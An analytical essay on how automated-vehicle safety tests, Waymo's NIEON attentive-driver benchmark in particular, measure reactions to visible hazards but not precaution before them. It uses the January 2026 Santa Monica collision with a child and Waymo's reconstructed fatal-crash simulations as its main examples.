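# Safety tests that start at the visible hazard and miss failures of anticipation and precaution

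## A collision near a school and the question it raised

Safety tests for automated vehicles commonly measure how a vehicle responds to a danger that has already appeared. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the road, testers record how soon the vehicle brakes or steers and its speed at any impact. They often compare the result with that of a human driver, usually a computer model of one, who meets the same danger from the same position and at the same speed. These tests cover an important skill, but they don't assess whether the vehicle should have been in that position at that speed. Much of what people call careful driving happens before a danger appears, such as when a driver slows beside parked cars or stays back until the view clears.

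This gap became the subject of public dispute in January 2026, after a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo defended the car with a comparison of this kind, while a federal regulator asked how the car had behaved before the child came into view.

### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest official account so far is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary page from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. According to the NTSB, at about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January, in clear weather, the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. The car, now empty, turned left into 24th Street and drove north. To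 its left, in the southbound lane, five vehicles were queued at the stop sign for Pearl Street.

A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went towards the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly mid-block, through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require medical transport.

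The girl and the Waymo car were visible to each other only briefly because the Suburban, fourth in line, was between them as the car approached from the front end of the queue. She ran out from the car's left, and the contact near its right headlight suggests she had almost cleared its path.

The collision happened in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjoining school zone with a 15-mph limit. A car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so even allowing for braking, the Waymo car had left the slower zone only about two seconds before it hit the girl. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thought it likely that the car had exceeded the 15-mph limit moments earlier. That is a fair guess, though a car speeding up after a turn might have stayed under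 the limit. Newton also reports that federal investigators had concluded that the robotaxi did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's page contains neither that conclusion nor any other judgment of the car's conduct.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, described the scene differently from the NTSB when it opened an investigation on 28 January. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child runs out from behind a "double parked SUV", with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB, which had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car, describes a line of traffic waiting at a stop sign. Waymo's crash report, which a tracking site reproduces as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), is closer to the NTSB's version, mentioning "vehicles stopped in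 the opposing lane" and no double parking.

The discrepancy affects what a driver could have expected. A double-parked car outside a school suggests that somebody is about to get out. Passengers seldom get out of vehicles queuing at a stop sign, although at drop-off time a parent in a slow queue may well let a child out early. In both accounts, a tall vehicle hid the girl. NHTSA also lists other children and a crossing guard nearby, whom the NTSB's page doesn't mention. According to a police statement carried by the broadcaster WHMI, the girl was outside the crosswalk and away from the guard.

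### Waymo's comparison and Koopman's objection

Within days, Waymo published its defence, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. Waymo said the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the stopped SUV, braked hard, and cut its speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car carries more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its system's "material safety benefit".

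Both figures come from Waymo. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph and the braking but has not published an impact speed, and the blog post gives the 14 mph without the calculation behind it. Waymo nonetheless stood by the comparison on 4 February, when its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee about the analysis, which used an "always attentive human driver" as the benchmark. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he concluded, "I believe that we mitigated harm."

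In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman objected to the choice of comparison. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years. He accepts that models of reaction are useful, but he thinks the right standard is a careful and competent human driver, who adjusts to the risks of the setting before any particular danger is visible. He considers it ordinary for a child to appear from among stopped cars at drop-off time: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff." Companies like to say that a pedestrian appeared "suddenly", and he remarks that it is hard to see how else anyone could appear from behind an SUV. On this view, the 14-mph human is the wrong comparison, because a careful driver would already have slowed down by the time the girl ran out.

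Koopman compared the case with another from the same month. On 17 January a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, struck the door of a parked vehicle as the driver opened it, and Zoox said that contact "was unavoidable". That may have been true once the door started to move, but Koopman argued that a human driver might have slowed or moved over in the lane beforehand, having noticed that someone had just parked in a busy shopping district, or simply that someone was sitting in the car. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, yet old drivers have much better safety records. He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route to avoid the school run.

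Koopman concedes that he does not know whether Waymo's cars adapt to such settings. He assumes that the company told the most favourable story it could and gives it no credit beyond that. The published facts allow at least two explanations for the car's speed of 17 mph, which is 8 mph below the limit at the place of impact. The software may have held the car to that speed because of the school and the queue, or the car may have been still accelerating to 25 mph after a left turn. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the record of actual and planned speeds needed to tell which explanation is right.

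Some local parents viewed Waymo's driving more favorably. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner, speaking for a street-safety group, says distracted and speeding human drivers are the most persistent threat to children. She credits Waymo's cars with quick reactions, but also with strict compliance at stop signs and consistent speeds, which concern how a car drives before any emergency. Camner compares the cars with the people who actually drive on the street, while Koopman compares them with how a driver there ought to behave.

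NHTSA opened its investigation to answer a question close to Koopman's, "whether the Waymo AV exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency said it would examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect inquiry, and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

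As of early December 2026, neither agency has published a finding. In September, the NTSB's page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and the probable cause as yet to be determined. A Reuters report of 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's January investigation but no outcome. Its main subject is a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about cars that drove past school buses with flashing red lights. The NTSB is also investigating those school-bus incidents, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report on them to take 12 to 24 months. The same interval would put the final report on this crash between early 2027 and early 2028.

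### The terms of the dispute, and its timeline

Waymo and Koopman are discussing different parts of the same drive. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a Waymo study, divides crash avoidance into two parts, before and after a **conflict** arises. A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them takes urgent action. **Conflict avoidance** is what a driver does to keep a conflict from arising, such as slowing near parked cars. **Collision avoidance** is urgent braking or steering once a conflict exists. Waymo's 6 mph and 14 mph figures both measure collision avoidance, whereas Koopman's complaint is about conflict avoidance.

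Until the girl came into view, the only reason for a driver on 24th Street to brake was the likelihood that a child would appear. A **latent hazard** is a danger that cannot yet be observed but that the situation makes likely, such as a child behind a stopped car near a school. **Precaution** is a change of behaviour made because of a latent hazard, before any hazard is observed. Conflict avoidance is broader because it also includes responses to visible hazards, such as easing off at the sight of a boy chasing a ball towards the kerb. Precaution is useful even when it does not prevent a conflict, because a driver who has already slowed has less speed to lose.

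Most conflicts begin when one road user, the **initiator**, does something surprising and another, the **responder**, has to react. In Santa Monica, the girl was the initiator and the Waymo car was the responder. The terms don't indicate who was at fault or how the responder had been driving beforehand.

A **reference driver** is a computer model of a human driver used as the standard for an automated one. Waymo's is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and it models only collision avoidance. The blog post about Santa Monica does not name its model, but the "fully attentive human driver" fits NIEON's description. Analysts compare the reference driver with the automated system by **counterfactual simulation**, a rerun of a real or constructed event with a different driver in one of the vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues started from reconstructions of fatal crashes that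 human drivers had over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated 16 conflicts with Waymo's software as the responder, and again with NIEON in its place. The equivalent simulation for Santa Monica keeps the girl, the queue and the approaching car as they were, but has a simulated human do the braking.

With these terms the events on 24th Street fall into a sequence, and the table marks the part that a reaction test scores.

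| Stage | Events in Santa Monica | What a driver could do | Scored by a reaction test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cues | Drop-off hour; the car stops in front of the school | Expect children; choose another street | No |
| Approach | The car turns into 24th Street and passes a queue of stopped vehicles | Slow down; keep away from the queue | No |
| Hidden movement | The girl leaves the fifth vehicle and heads for the gap | Spot an open door or a moving figure, if any of it shows | No |
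| Emergence | The girl begins to appear from behind the Suburban | Recognise the conflict | Yes: the clock starts |
| Response | The car brakes from 17 mph | Brake or steer | Yes |
| Contact | The car hits the girl, at under 6 mph by Waymo's account | Nothing further | Yes: impact speed is the result |

The scored part of the test probably lasts about a second. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at roughly 0.8 g, so dropping from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds, and the system also needed time to respond. The first cues, however, were available before the car turned the corner. The exact start of the scored part is less clear than it looks in the table, because the car and the running girl may have been on a collision course for a moment before any part of her was visible.

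NHTSA has also asked for evidence on the earlier rows. In a request for information, it asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. The girl crossed only four vehicles back from the stop sign, so the car was probably still around the corner on Pearl Street when those 30 seconds began. The agency also asked how Waymo maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. Waymo has replied, but the public copy of its reply includes these questions without the answers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged from behind the car.

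## How the attentive-driver benchmark measures a reaction

Waymo's figures of 6 mph and 14 mph for the Santa Monica collision depend on when its software and the simulated human driver each began to brake. To predict when a human would brake, an analyst needs a response time and a point from which to count it, called the **stimulus onset**. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets this point, for instance by telling people to press a pedal when a light comes on. Drivers on the road get no such instructions, and many dangers build up gradually.

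*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) supplies the timing method for NIEON, Waymo's reference driver. The paper, by four Waymo researchers, describes a driver on a main road as another car approaches from a side street. The other car should give way, but it keeps a steady speed and pulls out. It was in view long before that, and for most of that time it looked like any car that was about to stop. Measuring the reaction from first sight would make the driver seem very slow, and it isn't obvious which later moment to choose.

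This kind of measurement also records less the better a driver anticipates. A driver who sees a red light ahead may slow down before the car in front does, which leaves no response time to measure. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, accept that the concept of a response time "makes little sense" in such cases.

Drivers may not respond immediately, even to a clear stimulus. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator data with recordings of everyday driving, describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response when an oncoming vehicle threatens a collision. How drivers behave depends on the time left, how uncertain they are and the escape routes available. A single reaction time for all types of conflict would not account for the waiting period.

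### Why fixed reaction times fail

Traditional accident analysis treats reaction time as a property of the driver. It assumes that detecting something, identifying it, deciding what to do and moving the foot together take a typical amount of time. In an influential 2000 paper, Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprise intrusions.

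Measured reaction times vary much more than these figures suggest, mostly because of the situation. Engström and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which a car ahead braked. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars when the braking began explained 88% of the differences between studies. The range was wider in four simulator studies that they examined themselves. Drivers took 1.04 seconds on average when a slower car 1.3 seconds ahead braked at 0.6 g. They took 3.16 seconds when a car 2.5 seconds ahead, travelling at their own speed, braked almost as hard. The second group had more time and at first saw little sign that they were closing in.

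A fixed response time therefore makes the benchmark driver too slow in sudden events, which makes the automated system look better by comparison, and too quick in gradual ones, which sets a standard that few people would meet. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the UN's rules for automated lane keeping nevertheless use fixed response times.

### Surprise as the starting signal

Engström and colleagues propose that drivers in a conflict respond to surprise, meaning evidence that contradicts what they expected to happen. As the evidence accumulates, the driver's belief shifts from the expected course of events to the dangerous one, and the driver acts when the new belief is strong enough. "Belief" here means a set of probabilities and need not involve conscious thought. The required strength is a compromise between braking unnecessarily on slight evidence and braking too late after waiting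 for certainty.

To apply this idea to a recorded or simulated conflict, an analyst first writes down an initial hypothesis, which is the normal behaviour that the driver expects from the other road user. The surprising alternative is the behaviour that creates the conflict. The analyst then marks two moments. The onset, T1, is the first evidence available to the driver that contradicts the initial hypothesis. The end, T2, is the point at which the evidence has settled the matter. The definitions differ by type of conflict:

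| Conflict | Initial hypothesis | Surprising alternative | Onset (T1) | End (T2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | It will keep going | It is braking and the driver must act | First surprising brake light or visible slowing | Its image in the driver's eye is widening by 0.05 radians per second |
| A car in the next lane cuts in | It will stay in its lane | It is moving into the driver's lane | It starts to move sideways | It starts to cross the lane line |
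| A car approaches on a side road | It will give way | It is crossing the driver's path | For example, it could now stop in time only by braking unusually hard | It crosses the edge of the driver's lane |

The word "surprising" in the first row means that the clock starts only when something happens that the driver would not expect. A brake light starts the clock on an open motorway, but not near a visible queue, at a junction or on a steep descent, where a driver would expect it. In those cases T1 moves to the first slowing that goes beyond what the driver expected, so the setting affects the calculation by delaying the start of the clock.

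The interval from T1 to T2 is the ramp-up time, a measure of how quickly the threat became plain. Engström and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from real drivers to predict response time from it, with both in seconds:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A threat that becomes obvious all at once has a ramp-up time of zero, and the predicted response comes 0.63 seconds after the onset. That time includes moving the foot to the brake and any delay before the car begins to slow. Each additional second of ramp-up adds about half a second to the predicted response time.

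The data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers during their daily driving. It contains about 3,800 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the volunteer's car was behind. Annotation is slow, so the researchers examined only 60 of these events. They removed those in which the driver looked away, was drowsy or never responded, along with a few that had technical problems, and kept 36. At most three of those were crashes. Ramp-up time and response time correlated at 0.55, so the line accounts for roughly 30% of the variation between events. It did better on the averages from the four simulator studies, explaining 62% of the variance, though for the slowest of them it predicted 2.36 seconds and the observed time was 3.16.

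This is a small sample, but it supports the main claim that a growing threat and a sudden one produce different response times. It is also biased in a way that matters for the dispute about precaution, because drivers who prevented a conflict by slowing early leave no crash or near-crash to sample. Engström and colleagues recognized part of this problem and tried to exclude events that had turned critical only because the driver took no precaution or responded late. They acknowledge that their filter, whether the driver had to brake "harder than usual" around the onset, is crude.

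### How a computer can measure surprise

In the version described so far, a person decides what counts as surprising, whereas Dinparastdjadid and colleagues calculate it using a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The network gives several possible paths, each with a probability, and a spread of uncertainty around every future position. Together these form a probability distribution that stands in for a driver's expectations.

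One type of measure takes a prediction made a second or two ago about the present moment and calculates a score from the probability it gave to the road user's current position. The standard formula, called surprisal, is −log P(x), where P(x) is that probability. It has two practical faults. Even the most likely outcome scores above zero, and because position is continuous, the score depends on the size of the sections into which the analyst divides the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues' replacement, Residual Information, is log(max P / P(x)), which compares the observed position with the most likely one. The score is zero when the two match and, with natural logarithms, about 4.6 when the observed position was a hundred times less likely than the most likely one.

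The other type of measure compares an old and a new prediction about the same future moment. Bayesian surprise measures how much the whole distribution has changed. But predictions normally sharpen as the moment approaches, so this measure can register surprise when nothing odd has happened, such as when a car that has been signalling changes lane. A second new measure, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that looked unlikely before and have now become more likely. It can detect hard braking early because braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on its current position.

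Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. With the Antithesis measure, surprise peaked higher and earlier when the comparison used an older prediction. The computed onset therefore still depends on how old a prediction the analyst chooses.

A measure of surprise also needs a rule for turning it into action. In a trial version by Engström and colleagues, surprise feeds a running total, and the simulated driver acts when the total reaches a threshold:

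dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + v(t)

A is the total, s is the surprise at time t, k sets how strongly surprise counts, λ makes the total decay over time, and v adds random noise. They calibrated the equation with hand-annotated response data, then tried it on a simulated cut-in. The NIEON that Scanlon and colleagues used in their fatal-crash simulations still relied on manual annotation of T1 and T2.

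### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car travels at 20 mph past a parked van, and a pedestrian walks out from behind the van at 2 metres per second, 10 metres ahead of the car. The initial hypothesis is that the lane will stay clear, and the alternative is that somebody is crossing it. T1 is when the pedestrian comes into view, 0.6 metres short of the lane and already heading into it. If T2 is when the pedestrian enters the lane, by analogy with the rule for crossing cars, then T2 comes 0.3 seconds after T1.

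With the published formula, the response time is 0.63 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.77 seconds. The car covers 6.9 metres in that time and would need another 6 metres to stop with NIEON's braking, so it hits the pedestrian at about 16 mph. The formula's figures are for rear-end conflicts and serve only as an illustration here, because Waymo has fitted separate models for other types of conflict.

The onset can't come earlier, because T1 is by definition the first *observable* evidence against the initial hypothesis. While the van hides the pedestrian, the driver has observed nothing that contradicts a clear lane. A foot visible beneath the van might count as evidence, but a school sign or a row of parked cars would not, because these make a pedestrian more likely without showing that anybody is crossing. With the same response time, a driver who had slowed to 15 mph because of such cues would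 have stopped in less than 9 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

The computed version of surprise doesn't solve this problem. As published, it compares a road user's movements with earlier predictions about that road user, and no such predictions exist for a pedestrian the sensors haven't yet detected. Even if a model did assign a probability to a hidden pedestrian appearing, a driver who gave the event a one-in-ten chance would register a surprisal of 2.3 when it happened, while one who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance would register 6.9. The smaller surprisal would add less to the running total, so the wary driver would respond later. In Green's figures, however, drivers respond fastest to expected events.

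Engström and colleagues acknowledge that their model for manual annotation can't represent a driver who slows down, moves a foot to the brake or pays closer attention because of cues that come before the conflict. They suggest that the wider theory could cover such precautionary behaviour, but leave that to future work.

### How NIEON brakes and swerves

Once the response time has passed, NIEON brakes in a pattern that Scanlon and colleagues based on human crashes and near-crashes. The car's deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ (a jerk of −30 m/s³ in their notation) until it reaches a maximum of 8.3 m/s², about 0.85 g. This takes 0.28 seconds, during which the car slows by only about 2.6 mph.

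NIEON can also swerve while braking. The simulated driver steers towards a point 4 metres to one side of its original path. The distance ahead to that point is 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in one second, or about 11 metres at 20 mph. Limits taken from human near-crashes restrict how sharply the car can move sideways, for example to a lateral acceleration of 6.4 m/s², and the steering wheel can turn no faster than 720 degrees per second.

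For each conflict, the analysts simulate braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. They discard swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object such as a sign or a raised kerb. When another vehicle is crossing, they may also rule out a swerve away from its direction of travel, because people are less likely to choose that side if the other vehicle might stop in their way. The best remaining result becomes NIEON's score.

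### An ideal driver in some respects

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, an article for general readers, presents NIEON as a driver who is always attentive and "simply does not exist in the human population". The claim is fair as far as attention goes, because every real driver sometimes glances at a mirror, a passenger or the dashboard, while NIEON is always looking towards the conflict. The model also uses a single estimate of response time for each situation, whereas real people's response times vary.

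The choice of manoeuvre gives NIEON an even larger advantage. Analysts pick its manoeuvre after seeing all three results, whereas a human has to pick a direction before knowing the outcome. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this advantage in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Researchers have paid less attention to how people choose. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, note that earlier experiments had concentrated on the timing of responses, and report a simulator study of how drivers select and carry out an escape manoeuvre. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* describes a lack of models that capture selection, timing and execution together across different scenarios.

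NIEON's reaction times, on the other hand, are ordinary. The fitted line gives roughly the average response of drivers who were watching the road, so many attentive people would react faster in a given conflict. Engström and colleagues could check from the video whether a driver was looking through the windscreen, but not whether the driver was daydreaming, and they warn that some inattentive or impaired drivers may remain in the data behind this average.

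NIEON models only how an attentive driver watches an emergency unfold and tries to avoid a collision. It leaves out the driver's choices before the conflict, such as speed, lane position, following distance and whether to wait for a better view.

### The judgement behind the timing

Applying the timing model takes a lot of human judgement. People define the normal and surprising behaviour for each type of conflict. Engström and colleagues found that about thirty model scenarios cover most real events, though some edge cases fit none. People also decide whether a particular brake light was surprising and set the thresholds. The researchers call the exact value of the threshold that marks T2 in rear-end conflicts, 0.05 radians per second, "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because it made the line fit well without losing too many events.

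For the SHRP2 data, two annotators separately marked T1 and T2 using the video and a trace of how fast the car ahead grew in the image. If their values differed by 0.3 seconds or more, they discussed the case until they agreed. For smaller differences, the first annotator settled the value after considering the second's. The annotators also had to judge the start of the driver's response from the car's acceleration, because the recordings had no reliable pedal data. Waymo has developed a replacement for this last judgement, which *Automated brake onset detection in naturalistic driving data* describes as a simple algorithm based on a piecewise linear model of acceleration.

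Three tenths of a second can matter a great deal. If both drivers in Waymo's Santa Monica comparison brake as NIEON does, from 17 mph, and reach the girl at the same point on the road, a driver who hits her at 14 mph started braking about 2 metres before contact, and one who hits her at 6 mph started about 4 metres before. At 17 mph a car covers the difference in a quarter of a second, so the whole advantage that Waymo reported could come from braking that much earlier. Placing the onset a quarter of a second sooner would make the simulated human look about as good as the car. Annotators can probably time a child emerging from behind an SUV more precisely than a gradual slowdown, but Waymo has not published the onset it used or how much a different one would change the 14 mph figure.

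### NIEON as a pass mark

Waymo uses NIEON both to explain single crashes and, in its Collision Avoidance Testing, to set the standard that new software must meet before driving without a human in a new area. Kusano and colleagues describe the programme as it stood in 2022, when Waymo was preparing to start in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test set for those cities contained more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them involving a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. In every scenario, the Waymo vehicle is the responder.

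The engineers build most scenarios from sensor data collected on a closed track with real vehicles or pedestrian mannequins, and create others entirely by computer. They run the candidate software in each scenario and compare it with NIEON on the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated risk is at least 1.5% for child pedestrians, 5% for collisions between vehicles, and 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

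Kusano and colleagues sort the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and type of road user. The software must do at least as well as NIEON within each group, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. This prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The software can still lose individual scenarios within a group, because Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require it to beat NIEON every time, partly because NIEON is scored on the best of its three manoeuvres. The San Francisco and Phoenix software met the standard within each group and across both broader categories.

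Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the 0.63 in the response-time formula, or its equivalent for other conflicts, which gives NIEON quicker reactions. It uses a quicker NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the value for either group, so outsiders can't tell how quick a human driver the software had to match.

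The choice of scenarios also makes this a test of reactions. Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many scenarios that NIEON handles easily or can't survive, because both drivers would have the same result. They vary NIEON's response time in steps and add scenarios if its failure rate doesn't change significantly in each group of scenarios. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive test of reactions, but it gives little reason to include cases where slowing down beforehand matters most, such as a child stepping out too close to the car for any reaction to help. Waymo also uses other methods, including simulated deployments that replay large amounts of ordinary driving, and doesn't present this test as sufficient by itself.

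The benchmark doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results don't predict a crash rate. The engineers try to cover the kinds of conflict a car might reasonably meet in the area, and they compare the test set with what happens in road testing. In one check, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each showing what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over. A quarter had no counterpart in the test set. Many of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways, and the engineers added scenarios to cover the gaps.

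Kusano and colleagues also report a software release that passed the test but had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian crossings. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The newer version had more collisions even though it braked earlier and harder, which the engineers considered more conservative. Compared with NIEON, it was worse by only one collision, because the car's earlier slowing also changed when NIEON began its own evasive action.

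## What the human baseline inherits from the system under test

NIEON doesn't model how a driver approaches a conflict, but a simulation still needs a starting speed and road position for the driver. Analysts take both from the automated car they are testing.

### The handover

Each comparison runs the same scene twice. In one run, the automated system drives from the approach to the stop or impact. In the other, the system drives the approach, and NIEON then takes control at the **handover point**, starting with the position, speed and heading the system gave the car. After its response time has passed, NIEON brakes or swerves. In their study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation.

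Both runs share the same approach to the hazard, so a mistake in it makes both results worse, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. If the automated car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast, the simulated human (NIEON) passes them at the same speed. If the car follows a van too closely, NIEON starts with the same short gap. The comparison also doesn't reveal the benefit of sensible driving, because when the car slows early, NIEON starts at the lower speed too.

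A formula for a driver who brakes in a straight line makes the cancelling explicit:

v² = v0² − 2a(d − v0·t)

Here v is the speed at impact, v0 is the approach speed, a is the deceleration, d is the distance to the point of contact when the clock starts, and t is the response time. The car travels v0·t before the brakes act, leaving the rest of d for braking. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

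The handover gives both drivers the same v0 and the same d. Suppose they also brake equally hard, and that both have started braking but still hit the pedestrian. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

v²(human) − v²(system) = 2a · v0 · (t(human) − t(system))

The distance cancels out, so the system beats the human whenever its response time is shorter, however fast the approach. The approach speed remains only as a multiplier, so raising it increases the gap in squared impact speed, and therefore in crash energy. This kind of comparison can't penalise a system for arriving too fast, and may show a larger benefit if it does.

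### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues' Chandler study is the most detailed published example of the handover. The researchers obtained records for 92 of the 107 fatal crashes recorded in the city from 2008 to 2017 and excluded one because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, the cars' data recorders. The firm's experts didn't know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would run the simulations.

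Waymo's software can replace only some of the people in these crashes. The researchers included only drivers of light vehicles without trailers, and they excluded crashes in places the software couldn't drive, such as roads with limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 initiators and 39 responders.

The software approached each scene in its own way and didn't have to copy the original driver's speeding or red-light running. At a different speed, its car would normally arrive too early or too late to meet the other road user, so the analysts adjusted the timing to bring the two together as in the original crash. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the results of these runs in 2021 in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, and the later study added NIEON.

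When the software replaced an initiator, it never started the conflict. In three of the 39 cases where it replaced a responder, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and nothing the car did could have helped. The other 36 were potentially avoidable.

The software avoided 20 of these 36 collisions through conflict avoidance alone, without any urgent manoeuvre, which the researchers defined as slowing at more than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. It detected the other road user's behaviour early enough for milder action. In one example from Scanlon and colleagues, a car inches into a junction to turn left, and the approaching Waymo vehicle slows in case the car keeps coming.

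Urgent action was necessary in the remaining 16 cases, and the researchers ran these again with NIEON taking over.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collision less severe than the original | 4 | 5 |
| Collision no less severe than the original | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

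With Waymo's system, 7% of the original injury risk remained, compared with 16% with NIEON. Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts in which NIEON crashed, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of the six, NIEON didn't brake or steer before impact.

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence by itself. The consistent advantage across six cases is more persuasive, but all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. They therefore test a narrow range of reactions. Both drivers avoided every collision in the seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, so the study gives no reason to expect either driver to do better than the other when a child runs out from behind an SUV.

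### What the handover does to the scores

Inheriting Waymo's earlier driving improves NIEON's results here. Across all 36 avoidable cases, Waymo's system avoided 32 collisions and NIEON avoided 30, but NIEON avoided 20 of its 30 because of how Waymo's software had driven before any emergency.

The injury figures for the 16 conflicts include a similar benefit. Scanlon and colleagues present them as the effect of collision avoidance alone, but they measure the reduction against the original fatal crash, whose driver may have been speeding. NIEON's 84% therefore reflects both its own reactions and the approach speed it took from Waymo's software. The handover removes the effect of the approach from the difference between 93% and 84%, but both figures still include it.

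The researchers couldn't completely separate the effect of a careful approach from that of emergency braking, because Waymo's software has no setting that turns the braking off. For the 16 conflicts, they assumed that a careful approach alone would have done nothing and gave each case the injury risk of the original crash. This makes their estimate for conflict avoidance, a 56% reduction in collisions, cautious, because a slower approach usually makes a crash less severe even when it doesn't prevent it.

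The 56% also doesn't compare Waymo's approach with a careful human's, because the study tests only Waymo's approach, with either Waymo's or NIEON's reactions. The drivers Waymo replaced had all been in fatal crashes, so they had avoided none of the 36. An attentive driver who kept to the limit and slowed for uncertain traffic would also have avoided some of them without urgent braking, but the study doesn't estimate how many.

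In one of the 16 conflicts, which Scanlon and colleagues describe in a footnote, NIEON's inherited speed made the estimated risk of serious injury slightly higher than in the original collision. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when a vehicle from a side road turned left across the driver's path. Waymo's software approached the same junction at the limit, so NIEON did too, and it could not slow to below the speed at which the human had crashed.

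The difference in risk was small, and driving at the speed limit isn't reckless. But NIEON is meant to represent better reactions than most drivers have, and here it did worse than a driver in a fatal crash because of its starting speed, which the model doesn't set. The case came to light only because the study also compared NIEON with the original driver. The comparison between NIEON and Waymo's system starts both cars at the same speed, so it would have shown nothing unusual.

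### The case for isolating reactions

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the comparison should be viewed only as an evaluation of when and how Waymo's system acted "once a conflict had already emerged". They note that NIEON doesn't account for behaviour such as "managing occlusions" (adjusting one's driving where something blocks the view), and suggest that a separate reference model for conflict avoidance would allow further evaluation.

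They also defend the design as deliberate because it isolates one skill, which is ordinary experimental practice. If NIEON approached at a different speed and had a milder collision, engineers couldn't tell whether it had reacted better or had just been going slower. With the approach held constant, a poor result points engineers to a problem in the car's perception, planning or braking. The study also reports conflict avoidance separately and calls it a primary means of preventing severe collisions.

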